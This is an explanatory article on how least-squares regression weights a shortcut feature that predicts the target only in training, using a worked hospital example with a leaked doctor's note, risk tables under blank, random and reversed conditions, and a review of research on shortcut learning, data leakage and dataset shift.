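# Linear regression with a shortcut feature that predicts the target only in training

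## The problem: a feature that predicts the target only in training

Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each input by a fixed weight and adding up the results. The weights come from training data, which consists of past examples with known answers. This works as long as the inputs keep the same relation to the answer later on. A shortcut is an input that tracks the answer closely in the training data but stops doing so once people use the model. Like any other input, it gets weight because this reduces the error on the training examples.

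The best-known illustration is in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which imagines a neural network trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow photographs in its training data show green pasture, and most of the camel photographs show desert. The network classifies these photographs well but mislabels cows on a sandy beach, because it has learned to classify the landscape, green for cow and beige for camel. Nothing went wrong in training, which was only meant to reduce error, and using the colour of the ground did reduce it. A model can therefore fit its training data very well and still fail on easy cases in use.

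That network is a thought experiment, though people often retell it as a finding. The evidence behind it is only about cows. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used a handful of photographs to show that a commercial recogniser identified a cow in a pasture with 99% confidence but missed or mislabelled cows by the sea. In their main experiment, which was much larger, they trained a classifier on pictures from fixed wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19% of pictures from the locations it had trained on and 41% from new locations in the same region, with the same kinds of animal. New locations differ in lighting and viewing angle as well as background, so the background may not account for the whole gap.

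### Terms and a running example

The same failure appears in a model with two inputs and two weights, small enough to solve by hand. Suppose a hospital wants to predict, on the day of admission, how well each patient will be a month later. Its records of past patients hold a blood measurement from the day of admission and a score from a note that a doctor wrote at the end of the month, after seeing how the patient had done. Someone exports the records into a table, including the note's score.

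The recovery, y, is the **target**, the quantity the model should predict. The blood measurement, x, is the **core feature**, an input whose relation to the target is the same in training and in use. The note's score, s, is the **shortcut**, an input that predicts the target in the training data but not in use. The score doesn't predict recovery in use because nobody has written the note yet on the day of admission.

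Two statistical terms are necessary for the set-up. The variance of a quantity is the average squared distance from its mean, and so measures its spread. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their distances from their means: positive when they tend to be high together, negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. In training, the example runs as follows:

- x has mean 0 and variance 1
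- y = x + e, with Var(e) = 1
- s = y + h, with Var(h) = 0.25

x, e and h are independent and follow Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions. e is the part of the recovery that the blood measurement does not capture, and h is the doctor's scoring error. Zero on each scale means an average patient.

Variances of independent quantities add, so Var(y) = 2 and Var(s) = 2.25. The covariance with y is 1 for x and 2 for s. Dividing each covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives a correlation with the target of about 0.71 for the blood measurement and 0.94 for the note. The note is a much better predictor, as expected, because a doctor wrote it knowing the answer.

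This is the first example in Arjovsky and colleagues' paper, in different units. In both, one variable affects the target and the target affects the other variable. Setting their adjustable variance to 4 and halving every value gives the numbers above.

A **linear model** with these inputs predicts ax + bs, where a and b are its **weights**. Its **squared error** on one patient is (y − ax − bs)². **Empirical risk minimisation** (ERM) means choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples. With squared error as the loss, this is ordinary least squares. The **training risk** is the expected squared error under the training distribution, which the patient records are drawn from. The **test risk** is the expected squared error under the distribution where the model is used. ERM minimises an estimate of the training risk and does not take the test risk into account.

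The **core-only predictor**, the best linear predictor that uses x and ignores s, has a = 1 and b = 0. Its error on each patient is e, so its training risk is 1. A model that copies the note has a = 0 and b = 1. Its error is y − s = −h, so its training risk is only 0.25. ERM produces neither model, since it uses both inputs, but it relies mostly on the note, so the copying model is close enough to show what can go wrong.

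### Three things that can happen to the shortcut

When the model is in use, the shortcut may be zero. This is the ordinary case in the hospital, where the note field is blank and the software fills in a 0. A model that copies the note then predicts an average recovery for everybody, so its risk is the variance of y, which is 2.

The shortcut may also become random. For example, a database fault might attach each note to the wrong patient, so that s keeps its variance of 2.25 but is independent of the patient's x and y. The copying model's risk is then the variance of y plus the variance of s, which is 2 + 2.25 = 4.25.

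The feature's correlation with the target may also reverse sign. Suppose an auditor runs the model on the completed records of a second hospital, where doctors score how ill the patient is instead of how well. Then s = −y + h, the copying model's error is 2y − h, and its risk is 4 × 2 + 0.25 = 8.25.

| Condition | The shortcut s | Risk when copying the note | Risk of the core-only predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
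| Training | y + h | 0.25 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Random | independent of x and y, variance 2.25 | 4.25 | 1 |
| Reversed | −y + h | 8.25 | 1 |

The core-only predictor does not use s, so its risk stays at 1 throughout and can serve as a baseline. A model's **excess test risk** is its test risk minus that of the core-only predictor. For the copying model, it is 1, 3.25 and 7.25 in the three conditions. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) order the cases the same way in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, where they warn that a correlation may be absent from future data or, worse, reversed.

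Image researchers have built rough counterparts of all three. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and fish, and separated each object from its background. They then blacked out the background, replaced it with one from a random class, or always replaced it with one from the next class on the list. The last change is the closest to a reversal that nine classes allow, because the background consistently points to a wrong class.

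They measured the effect of the background's class alone by comparing pictures with random backgrounds to pictures with pasted backgrounds of the correct class, since both sets had been edited in the same way. Accuracy was 13 to 22 percentage points lower with random backgrounds for models trained on the nine classes, and 6 to 14 points lower for models trained on the full ImageNet. The models still classified 54 to 78% of the random-background pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. The models were using both the object and the background, much as ERM uses both x and s.

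Newer models also have this problem. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 of them and found that accuracy was roughly 9 to 19 points lower with the worst-matched backgrounds than with the best-matched ones. Removing the natural background lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 points. With a minority of backgrounds, more often human surroundings than nature scenes, accuracy instead rose as the mismatch grew.

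In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) predicted a numerical target, how often one search algorithm beats another on a numerical problem, from summary features of the problem. Both algorithms use only the ranking of the values they find, so stretching the values without changing their order leaves the target the same but alters many of the features. A model with all the features explained 85% of the target's variance on the original test problems and 23% on the stretched ones. A model restricted to features that the stretching cannot alter explained 45% on both. This matches the pattern in the table's last column, where performance is worse in familiar conditions but unaffected by the change.

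### Leakage and dataset shift

A fitted model is usually checked by measuring its error on data held back at random. In the hospital this check would not reveal the problem, because the held-back patients have notes too. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on new data of the same kind but fails on data that differ systematically. In the paper's toy demonstration, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the picture and moons in the other two corners. A small network passed the ordinary test but did no better than guessing once position no longer indicated the shape. The paper uses "shortcut" for the rule, but in a linear model the rule is just a list of weights, so it is simpler to use the word for the input.

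A similar problem to the one with the note occurs in real hospital data. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained models to predict death in hospital from diagnostic billing codes alone, which staff finalise only after discharge. Given one held-out admission that ended in death and one that didn't, logistic regression (the linear model for yes-or-no outcomes) ranked the first as the greater risk 97.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The codes with the largest weights included cardiac arrest and brain death. Some codes record long-standing conditions such as diabetes, which a doctor would know about at admission, so some of that accuracy is legitimate. But a code for brain death doesn't help forecast a death a week ahead. Of 92 published studies that predicted events within a single hospital stay from the same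 family of databases, 37 used codes from that stay, although the databases' documentation warns against it.

Practitioners call this data leakage, which means training on information that will not be available at the time of prediction. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it more broadly, as a misleading relationship between inputs and target that arises from how the data were collected, sampled or processed. They collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. The hospital note is what they call a feature that is not legitimate. Their example is a model that predicts high blood pressure from whether the patient takes drugs for it. On their account, judging whether a feature is legitimate requires knowledge of the field, so inspecting the values in the column is not enough.

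Dataset shift is the wider term for any difference between training and use in the joint distribution of inputs and target, so all three conditions count. In covariate shift, the mildest kind, the mix of inputs changes but the best prediction for a given input stays the same. The running example is worse because the best prediction from x and s together changes, even though the relation between x and y does not. In the training records, a note score of 0 is strong evidence of a roughly average recovery, whereas a 0 that stands for a blank field gives no information about recovery.

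Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish leakage from the failure of a valid result to generalize to a different population. The blank note is leakage by that distinction, and the hospital could have caught it by asking when staff fill in each column. The reversed note is closer to a shift between populations, and nobody at the first hospital could have found it in that hospital's records. The two problems need different precautions, even though the fitted weights are the same in both cases.

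### The word "spurious"

Much of this literature calls an input like the note a spurious feature, but some researchers object to the term. Bell and Wang (2024) explain in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that, in statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one that arises by chance or because a third variable drives both quantities. The note doesn't fit this definition because the target causes the shortcut, since the doctor wrote down a high score because the patient had recovered well. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the word for this reason. In their model, the label also causes features whose behaviour varies from one environment (a part of the data with its own conditions) to another. They object that recent work applies "spurious" to any feature that correlates with the label without causing it.

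Machine-learning authors usually don't define spurious correlations causally. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when they do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and found a causal definition in only 12. In these reviewed papers, 126 called a correlation spurious because it fails to carry over to new data, and 104 because it is irrelevant to the task. Some gave both reasons.

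A correlation can be spurious in the statistical sense but not in the machine-learning sense, or the other way around. The range of the tide and the brightness of the night both depend on the moon, so to a statistician the correlation between them is spurious. Yet it is stable, and Bell and Wang point out that one could predict the tide from the brightness fairly well. The note is the opposite case because it is causally connected to the recovery but useless as a predictor on the day of admission.

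Rosenfeld and colleagues seem right about the terminology, though it makes little difference to the fitting. Least squares uses only averages, variances and covariances, so it would return the same weights whether the note caused the recovery, resulted from it or shared a cause with it. The causal structure matters for judging which relations are likely to last.

A less obvious difference in usage matters more for the mathematics. Tanaka and colleagues require that the spurious feature carry information about the target that the core feature lacks in training, and that it carry none in use. The note meets this requirement if it is blank or random in use. The reversed note does not quite meet it, because it still carries the information with the sign flipped, and someone who knew of the flip could exploit it. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) uses the same word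 for a setting in which the labels depend on the core feature alone, so the spurious feature adds nothing once the core feature is known. In the running example the note adds a good deal, because s = x + e + h contains e, the part of the recovery that the blood measurement misses. No weight on x can supply that part, so weight on s lowers the training error.

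## What least squares learns from unlimited data

The weights fitted to a finite set of records depend partly on which patients it includes. As records accumulate, this dependence shrinks and the weights settle on fixed values, the **population solution**. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a statistics textbook, defines these as the weights that minimise the expected squared error over the whole distribution instead of the average over a sample. For the hospital, a few lines of algebra give weights of 0.2 on the blood measurement and 0.8 on the note.

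### The normal equations

At the minimum, the model's error, y minus the prediction, must be uncorrelated with each input. If predictions tended to be too low for patients with high note scores, slightly more weight on s would improve them. Adding t to the weight on s changes the risk by −2t × E[s × error] + t² × E[s²], where E means the expected value. If E[s × error] is not zero, a small enough t with the same sign lowers the risk, so E[s × error] must be zero at the minimum. The same argument applies to x.

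The core-only predictor fails this condition. Its error is e, and the note contains e, so E[s × error] is 1. Adding a weight of 0.1 on the note, with the weight on x still at 1, changes the training risk by −0.2 + 0.0225, from 1 to 0.8225. ERM therefore moves away from the core-only predictor even if it starts there.

Setting both expected products to zero gives the **normal equations**:

- E[x(y − ax − bs)] = 0
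- E[s(y − ax − bs)] = 0

Every variable has mean 0, so the model needs no constant term and these expectations are just variances and covariances. The covariance of x with s is 1, because s = x + e + h and x is independent of e and h. The other values are the ones already worked out: variances of 1 for x and 2.25 for s, and covariances with y of 1 for x and 2 for s. The equations become:

- 1 = a + b
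- 2 = a + 2.25b

Subtracting the upper line from the lower leaves 1 = 1.25b, so b = 0.8 and a = 0.2.

Keeping the noise variances as symbols gives the general rule. The lower equation is then 1 + Var(e) = a + (1 + Var(e) + Var(h))b, and subtracting 1 = a + b leaves Var(e) = (Var(e) + Var(h))b. Hence:

- b = Var(e) / (Var(e) + Var(h))
- a = 1 − b = Var(h) / (Var(e) + Var(h))

Lu, Wu and colleagues give the same formula in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), for a version of Arjovsky and colleagues' example in which each variable has its own noise level. They describe the noise levels as standard deviations, but the formula is correct only for variances. With the standard deviations used here, 1 and 0.5, it would give weights of about 0.33 and 0.67 instead of the correct 0.2 and 0.8.

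The formula does not include the variance of x. If the blood measurement varied more from patient to patient, it would explain a larger share of the differences in recovery, but least squares would still give it a weight of 0.2. The weight depends on how much variation in recovery the blood measurement leaves unexplained, compared with how much error the doctor makes in scoring.

The results so far do not require Gaussian variables, but when all the variables are jointly Gaussian, the best linear predictor is also the best predictor of any kind. A neural network that reached the lowest possible training risk with these two inputs would also compute 0.2x + 0.8s, so the shortcut's weight does not result from using a simple model.

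### Partial regression

**Partial regression** finds b without solving for both weights at once. It removes from y and from s the part that x can explain, then regresses what remains of y on what remains of s.

1. Predict y from x alone. The best weight is 1, and the remainder is y − x = e.
2. Predict s from x alone. The best weight is again 1, and the remainder is s − x = e + h.
3. Predict the remainder of y from the remainder of s. The best weight is their covariance divided by the variance of e + h, which is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8.

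By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, this equals the weight from the full regression. *A First Course in Causal Inference* states the theorem for both a population and a sample, and adds that step 1 is optional. Predicting y from e + h also gives 0.8, because the extra part of y is x, which is independent of e + h. Step 2 is essential, because predicting y from the untouched note gives 2 / 2.25, or about 0.89, which is the best weight for a model that has no blood measurement.

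The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem shows that an input's regression weight comes from regressing the target on what is left of that input after the other inputs have been used to predict it linearly. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives this as a more literal meaning of the weight than the common reading, which is the effect of one input with the others held constant. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) stresses that the result is pure linear algebra and assumes nothing about how the data arose. It therefore holds exactly in the hospital's own table, however few patients are in it.

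The remainders also show how far the model should trust the note. Once it has taken x into account, s − x is a noisy reading of e, the part of the recovery that x misses, such as the effect of an infection in the second week. A fifth of that reading's variance is scoring error, so the best guess of e is 80% of the reading. The full prediction is then

x + 0.8(s − x) = 0.2x + 0.8s.

In other words, the model starts from what the blood measurement suggests and moves 80% of the way towards the note.

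The same numbers come from treating x and s as separate estimates of the recovery, with error variances of 1 and 0.25. Fisher weighting, a standard rule that *A First Course in Causal Inference* sets as an exercise, weights independent unbiased estimates of a fixed quantity in proportion to the inverses of their variances. The inverses here are 1 and 4, so the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the combined variance is 1/5. The recovery isn't a fixed quantity, so the rule's conditions don't strictly hold. But the algebra is the same, because when a + b = 1 the model's error is ae − bh, and e and h are independent.

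### Why the blood measurement loses weight

Least squares gives the blood measurement a weight of 1 when it is the only feature. Adding the note reduces that weight to 0.2, although the relation between the measurement and recovery has not changed.

The reason is that the weight on x now measures how recovery differs with x among patients with the same note score. Suppose two patients both scored 0, but one had a blood measurement one unit higher. Their equal scores suggest that they recovered about equally well, so the patient who looked better on admission probably had worse luck afterwards. That patient's e is 0.8 lower on average, so the expected difference in recovery is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

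In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) warn researchers estimating the effect of x on y against using an input that is itself an effect of y, which they call a bad control. Holding that input fixed creates an association between x and the noise in y, although the two are independent in the population as a whole, and this distorts the weight on x.

*Linear Models* (Pearl, 2013) gives a formula for the size of the distortion, which provides an independent check. With every variable rescaled to variance 1, the weight on x shrinks by the factor (1 − δ²) / (1 − α²δ²), where α is the correlation between x and y and δ is the correlation between y and s. Here α² is 1/2 and δ² is 8/9, so the factor is (1/9) / (5/9) = 1/5, and the weight falls from 1 to 0.2.

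The value 0.2 is badly wrong as a measure of how much recovery rises with the blood measurement, but it gives the best prediction when the finished note is available, as it was in every training record.

### What the weights cost in use

The risk in each condition is the sum of the variances of the independent parts of the error y − 0.2x − 0.8s.

| Condition | Error of the fitted model | Risk of the fitted model | Core-only predictor | Always predicting 0 |
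|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.2e − 0.8h | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Zero | 0.8x + e | 0.64 + 1 = 1.64 | 1 | 2 |
| Random | 0.8x + e − 0.8s | 0.64 + 1 + 1.44 = 3.08 | 1 | 2 |
| Reversed | 1.6x + 1.8e − 0.8h | 2.56 + 3.24 + 0.16 = 5.96 | 1 | 2 |

In training, x drops out of the error because the two weights add up to 1. The remaining error is a fifth of e, which contributes 0.2² = 0.04 to the risk, plus four fifths of the scoring error, which contributes 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.16. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the note. Adding the note to the blood measurement cuts the training risk from 1 to 0.2, whereas adding the blood measurement to the note only cuts it from 0.22 to 0.2.

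When the field is blank, the model predicts 0.2x. Its error consists of e, which no model can predict on the day of admission, and 0.8x, which a model could have predicted because x is available. When the notes are random, both terms remain, and using another patient's note adds 0.64 × 2.25 = 1.44 to the mean squared error.

The prediction error is largest when the note is reversed. The prediction should rise by 1 for each unit of x, but it rises by 0.2 through the direct weight and falls by 0.8 through the note, so it is off by 1.6. It is off by 1.8 for each unit of e, because e has no direct weight to offset the note. Only the scoring error contributes the same amount as before.

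With random or reversed notes, the fitted model does worse than always predicting 0. With blank notes, it does a little better than always predicting 0, but it reduces the error by only 0.36 of the 1 possible with the blood measurement.

### The lost weight on the core feature

When the note field is blank at test time, the excess risk of 0.64 comes entirely from the reduced weight on the blood measurement x. Least squares lowered that weight from 1 to 0.2 because the note also predicts the target in training. The weight of 0.8 on the note multiplies zero, so it has no effect on the prediction. For any weights a on x and b on the note, the error is (1 − a)x + e, so the risk is (1 − a)² + 1 and the excess is (1 − a)². A model with weights of 1 on x and 0.8 on the note would therefore do as well in this condition as the core-only predictor.

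For a patient whose blood measurement is one unit above average, the core-only predictor gives 1 and the fitted model gives 0.2. The fitted model's predictions are all on the right side of average, but only a fifth as far from it as they should be. They are still in the right order, so a hospital that used the model only to pick the 10% of patients with the worst outlook would choose the same people as it would with the core-only predictor.

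A hospital that relied on the predicted values, rather than just their order, would have a bigger problem. Suppose it gave extra care to anyone with a predicted recovery below −1. The core-only predictor would flag about 16% of patients, but the fitted model would flag only those with a blood measurement below −5, or about one patient in 3.5 million. Checking only the order of the predictions would not reveal this error.

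This assumes that a blank field means an average score. Many real scores start at 0, so a blank that the software reads as 0 would look like a very poor recovery. If it counted as two standard deviations below average, which is 3 points on this scale, every prediction would drop by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. The weight on s would then add 2.4² = 5.76 to the risk, on top of the loss from x, and bring the total to 7.4, higher than with the reversed note.

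An offset of d points adds 0.64d², which has no upper limit. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) shows a related result for linear causal models more generally, that large changes in how the variables arise produce large gaps in risk between predictors that use different sets of features. The offset does not affect the core-only predictor, which puts no weight on s. According to *Domain adaptation under structural causal models* (2020), a predictor built on the causes of the target has the lowest worst-case risk when the inputs may change arbitrarily. This requires that the target still depend on its causes in the same way, as it does in the hospital.

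The predictor with the lowest worst-case risk may not have the lowest risk under particular conditions. Kostin and colleagues define excess risk relative to the best predictor under the new conditions, not the core-only predictor. The two baselines are the same when the note is blank or random, because no linear predictor can then beat the core-only one. They differ when the note is reversed, because 0.2x − 0.8s accounts for the reversal and brings the risk back to 0.2. Relative to this predictor, the fitted model's excess risk is 5.76 instead of 4.96, and the core-only predictor's is 0.8.

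### How the doctor's accuracy moves the weight

So far Var(h) has been 0.25, which means the doctor's scores are fairly accurate. Changing Var(h) while keeping Var(e) at 1 shifts weight between the two features.

| Var(h) | Weight on x | Weight on s | Training risk | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.98 | 3.95 | 7.89 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.64 | 3.08 | 5.96 |
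| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.28 | 1.76 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

In the random column, the note keeps whatever variance it had in training, which is 2 + Var(h).

When the scorer is almost perfect, the note is nearly a copy of the recovery. The model then gives the blood measurement almost no weight, makes almost no error in training, and does barely better than always predicting 0 when the note field is blank. When the scorer is very poor, the note contains so little information that least squares learns something close to the core-only predictor without any intervention.

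In between, the better the model does in training, the worse it does in use. Because Var(e) is 1, the training risk equals a, so the excess with a blank note is (1 − training risk)². A hospital that chose between two such tables of records by training risk would pick the one with the more accurate notes, and its model would do worse on the day of admission.

ERM always gives s some weight here, as long as the blood measurement misses part of the recovery and the note contains that part, but the harm can be tiny. In the table, when the doctor's scoring variance is 99, the excess with a blank note is 0.0001, too small for anyone at the hospital to notice. This qualifies the claim by Lu and colleagues that no method that purely minimises training error would work in this setting.

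Only the ratio of Var(h) to Var(e) affects the weights, so improving the blood test changes them in the same way as making the doctor less accurate. If a better test cut Var(e) from 1 to 0.25, the two variances would be equal and each feature would get a weight of 0.5. The weight on s is zero when the part of the note that x does not explain is uncorrelated with e, as in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*.

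## Why more training data does not help

A hospital whose model does badly on the day of admission might collect more records. This makes the fitted weights more precise, but they converge to 0.2 on the core feature and 0.8 on the shortcut, while the core-only predictor has weights of 1 and 0.

### Sampling error and the learning curve

Weights fitted to n records differ from the core-only weights partly because of sampling error, which depends on which patients are in the table. More records reduce this error, but they don't reduce the difference of 0.8 on each weight between the population solution and the core-only weights.

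The standard error of a weight is its standard deviation across possible samples. For b, the weight on the note, it can be calculated by partial regression. The fitted model's error has variance 0.2, and the part of the note that x does not explain has variance 1.25. The variance of b is therefore about 0.2 / (1.25n) = 0.16/n, so its standard error is about 0.4/√n, which is 0.04 with 100 records and 0.004 with 10,000. The same calculation gives a standard error of 0.6/√n for the weight on x.

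A 95% confidence interval for b would run from about 0.72 to 0.88 with 100 records, and from 0.792 to 0.808 with 10,000. Both intervals are valid only for the population solution. The estimated weight is 20 standard errors from 0 in the smaller sample and 200 in the larger one, so the extra records only make an analyst more certain that the note's weight is justified.

A learning curve shows how risk changes with the number of examples. When the note is blank, the excess test risk is (1 − a)². Its average over samples is the square of the average gap plus the variance of a, or about

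0.64 + 0.36/n.

The excess has the same form in the other two conditions, at about 2.08 + 0.72/n with random notes and 4.96 + 1.04/n with reversed ones. In each case the first term is the excess of the population solution, which more records cannot reduce. With a blank note, a model fitted to the blood measurement alone on four records would have an average risk of 1.5, lower than the 1.64 of a model fitted to both inputs on unlimited records.

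For Gaussian inputs, *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) shows that the expected risk on new patients from the training distribution exceeds that of the best linear predictor by exactly σ²d / (n − d − 1), where d is the number of weights and σ² is the variance of the best predictor's error. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives a three-line proof that averages the variances of the fitted weights over all possible samples. With d = 2 and σ² = 0.2, the formula gives 0.4/(n − 3). Replacing n with n − 3 also makes the learning curves above exact.

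### The contrast with overfitting

More data does cure overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training sample. Suppose the hospital's table kept the blood measurement but had 49 columns of random numbers instead of the notes. With 100 records, some of those columns would correlate with recovery by chance, and least squares would give them weight. The formula now has d = 50 and σ² = 1, so the excess is 50/(n − 51).

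| Records | Standard error of b | Risk on new patients with notes | Excess risk with blank notes | Excess risk with 49 random columns instead of the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.204 | 0.644 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.2004 | 0.6404 | 0.053 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.20004 | 0.64004 | 0.005 |

With 100 records, the random columns do more harm than the note, and the model is about as bad as always predicting 0. With 10,000 records, the random columns do almost no harm. Each one's true covariance with recovery is zero, and the estimates approach zero as records accumulate. The note's covariance with recovery is 2 in the training distribution, so more records move the estimate closer to 2.

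Overfitting is also easier to notice than a shortcut. With 100 records, the model with random columns has an average squared error of about 0.5 on the patients it was fitted to and 2.02 on new ones. For the model with the note, the two errors are 0.196 and 0.204, so an analyst who compared them would find nothing wrong.

### What the guarantee for ERM covers

Learning theory offers a general reason to trust ERM. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, start from a sample large enough that every model under consideration has an average training loss within ε/2 of its expected loss. The argument then takes three steps:

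1. The expected loss of the model that ERM chooses is at most ε/2 above its training loss.
2. Its training loss is no higher than that of any rival, because ERM chose it for that reason.
3. The rival's training loss is at most ε/2 above the rival's expected loss.

The chosen model's expected loss is therefore within ε of the best available model's. Throughout, "expected loss" means the average loss over the distribution that the training examples came from.

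The lowest possible training risk in the hospital is 0.2, and the model fitted by ERM is within 0.4/(n − 3) of it on average. Another fitting method could not improve much on this, so the fault isn't that least squares makes poor use of the records. Mourtada proves that when the expected target is a linear function of the inputs, as it is here, ordinary least squares has the lowest possible worst-case excess risk over all true weights.

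The textbook also splits ERM's risk into two parts. Approximation error is the lowest risk any model in the chosen class can reach, and estimation error is the rest, which comes from the finite sample. For the hospital, these are 0.2 and 0.4/(n − 3). Practitioners usually reduce approximation error with a more flexible model and estimation error with more data. The 0.64 is in neither part, because both describe risk under the training distribution.

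### Validation on similar records

Held-out patients also have notes, so a hospital that used their records to choose between models would pick the fitted model, which has a risk of 0.2 on those records, compared with 1 for the core-only predictor. However, the fitted model is worse in all three test conditions.

With 100 held-out patients, the measured difference between the two models would be 0.8 with a standard error of about 0.14, so the hospital would almost never choose the core-only predictor. A larger validation set would make the wrong choice even more certain. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* reports the same pattern in simulations and on pictures of boats and trucks. At a fixed penalty, the models that had learned more of the spurious correlation had lower loss on test data like the training data.

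Results on real benchmarks are usually better than this. Across many image models, higher accuracy on familiar data tends to come with higher accuracy on unfamiliar data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that this overall trend can conceal large groups of cases where the opposite holds. They trained 1,800 models to detect abnormal findings in chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. Over the whole test set, the correlation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar X-rays was 0.86. They then searched for images on which the correlation was negative and found a subset of 55,000 where it was −0.60.

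The researchers searched for a negative correlation, which makes one easier to find, so the result should be discounted somewhat. But they measured the correlation on models they had not used in the search, and random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The size of the problem also varied a lot. In a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation had only 250 of 3,929 images. Validation on familiar data seems to be a reasonable guide for some datasets and a bad one for others, and researchers can't tell which from the familiar data alone.

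### Two hospitals with the same table

Perhaps some other method could look at the training records and work out that the note is untrustworthy. A simple argument rules this out.

A second hospital could have a table with exactly the same distribution as the first, but with s recording the result of a scan on the day of admission. The scan forecasts recovery very well, and every new patient will have one. The best predictor at this hospital is 0.2x + 0.8s, with a risk of 0.2, and ignoring s would raise the risk to 1. At the first hospital, s will be blank for new patients, so the same predictor has a risk of 1.64, and ignoring s would lower it to 1.

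A method that uses only the table must treat both hospitals alike, and a larger table doesn't help, because the two distributions are identical. If the first hospital's notes are blank, a program could use the blood measurement alone whenever s is exactly 0. This fails if the notes are instead attached to the wrong patients, because a wrong note still produces an ordinary-looking score. Any pair of weights then has a risk at least 0.29 above the lowest possible at one or both hospitals. The best compromise, about 0.79 on x and 0.33 on s, has a risk 0.29 above the lowest possible at each.

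*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version for data pooled from several environments without labels showing which environment each example came from. In its example, the target and both inputs are 0 or 1. The first input matches the target in 75% of examples and the second in 85%. The first input may be stable, while the second matches 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Alternatively, the second may be stable, while the first matches 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. The pooled data are identical in both cases, but the stable input, which is the one worth keeping, is different.

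One experiment tested this with pictures of handwritten digits, using shape as one input and colour as the other. Shape was the stable input in the first dataset, and colour was in the second. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) had almost the same training accuracy on both, 86.4% and 86.3%. When the unstable input was reversed at test time, so that it matched the target only 10% of the time, ERM's accuracy was 14.5% on the first dataset and 80.1% on the second. It did well on the second because the stable input was also the stronger one. A method that tries to infer the environments had the opposite result, with 67.2% on the first and 17.8% on the second. Only a method that received the environment labels did reasonably well on both.

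The argument applies to methods that use only inputs and targets. The hospital has other information, such as the date the doctor wrote each note, which is enough to distinguish its situation from the second hospital's. More rows of the same three columns would not add this information.

### When more data makes the model worse

In the running example, adding records slightly lowers the average excess, towards a floor of 0.64, and never raises it. In other settings, the test risk can rise as more data are added.

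In *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2025) show this for ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights to the training loss. With few examples, the penalty keeps every weight near 0, and with many examples, the weights approach the population solution. Their model has many inputs, whose distribution stays the same between training and use, but the true weights change. They set the penalty to the value that works best on the training distribution.

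The simplest case has independent inputs of equal variance. A fraction q of the signal comes from inputs that keep their weights, and the remaining inputs stop predicting the target after training. A model with no data predicts 0 and misses the stable part, which adds q to its error. A model with unlimited data gets the stable part right but includes the obsolete part in every prediction, which adds 1 − q to its error. More data therefore helps if more than half of the signal is stable and hurts if less than half is. The amount of noise in the target doesn't affect this threshold.

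With equal variances, the test risk either only rises or only falls as training data is added. It can change direction when the variances differ, because a model needs more data to learn the effect of an input that varies little. If the unstable inputs have low variance, the risk first falls as the model learns the stable inputs, then rises as it learns the unstable ones. If the unstable inputs have high variance, the model learns them first, so the risk rises and later falls. A hospital in the second situation might see its model get worse with more records and stop adding data too early.

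Nguyen and colleagues also tested the effect on real images. They trained linear classifiers on 10,000 to 60,000 pictures of digits or clothing. They then broke each test picture into statistical components and shuffled some of them between pictures, so that the shuffled components no longer indicated the class. When few components remained reliable, classifiers trained on more pictures were less accurate. Because the shift was artificial, the experiment tests the theory more than it measures how often the problem occurs in practice.

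Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) state in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that larger datasets do not fix the failure and may make it worse, but their evidence on dataset size is limited to a synthetic task with one useful input, 299 irrelevant ones and a few hundred examples. When they flipped 20% of the training labels at random, accuracy on shifted data fell as the dataset grew, even though accuracy on familiar data rose. Without flipped labels, accuracy rose on both.

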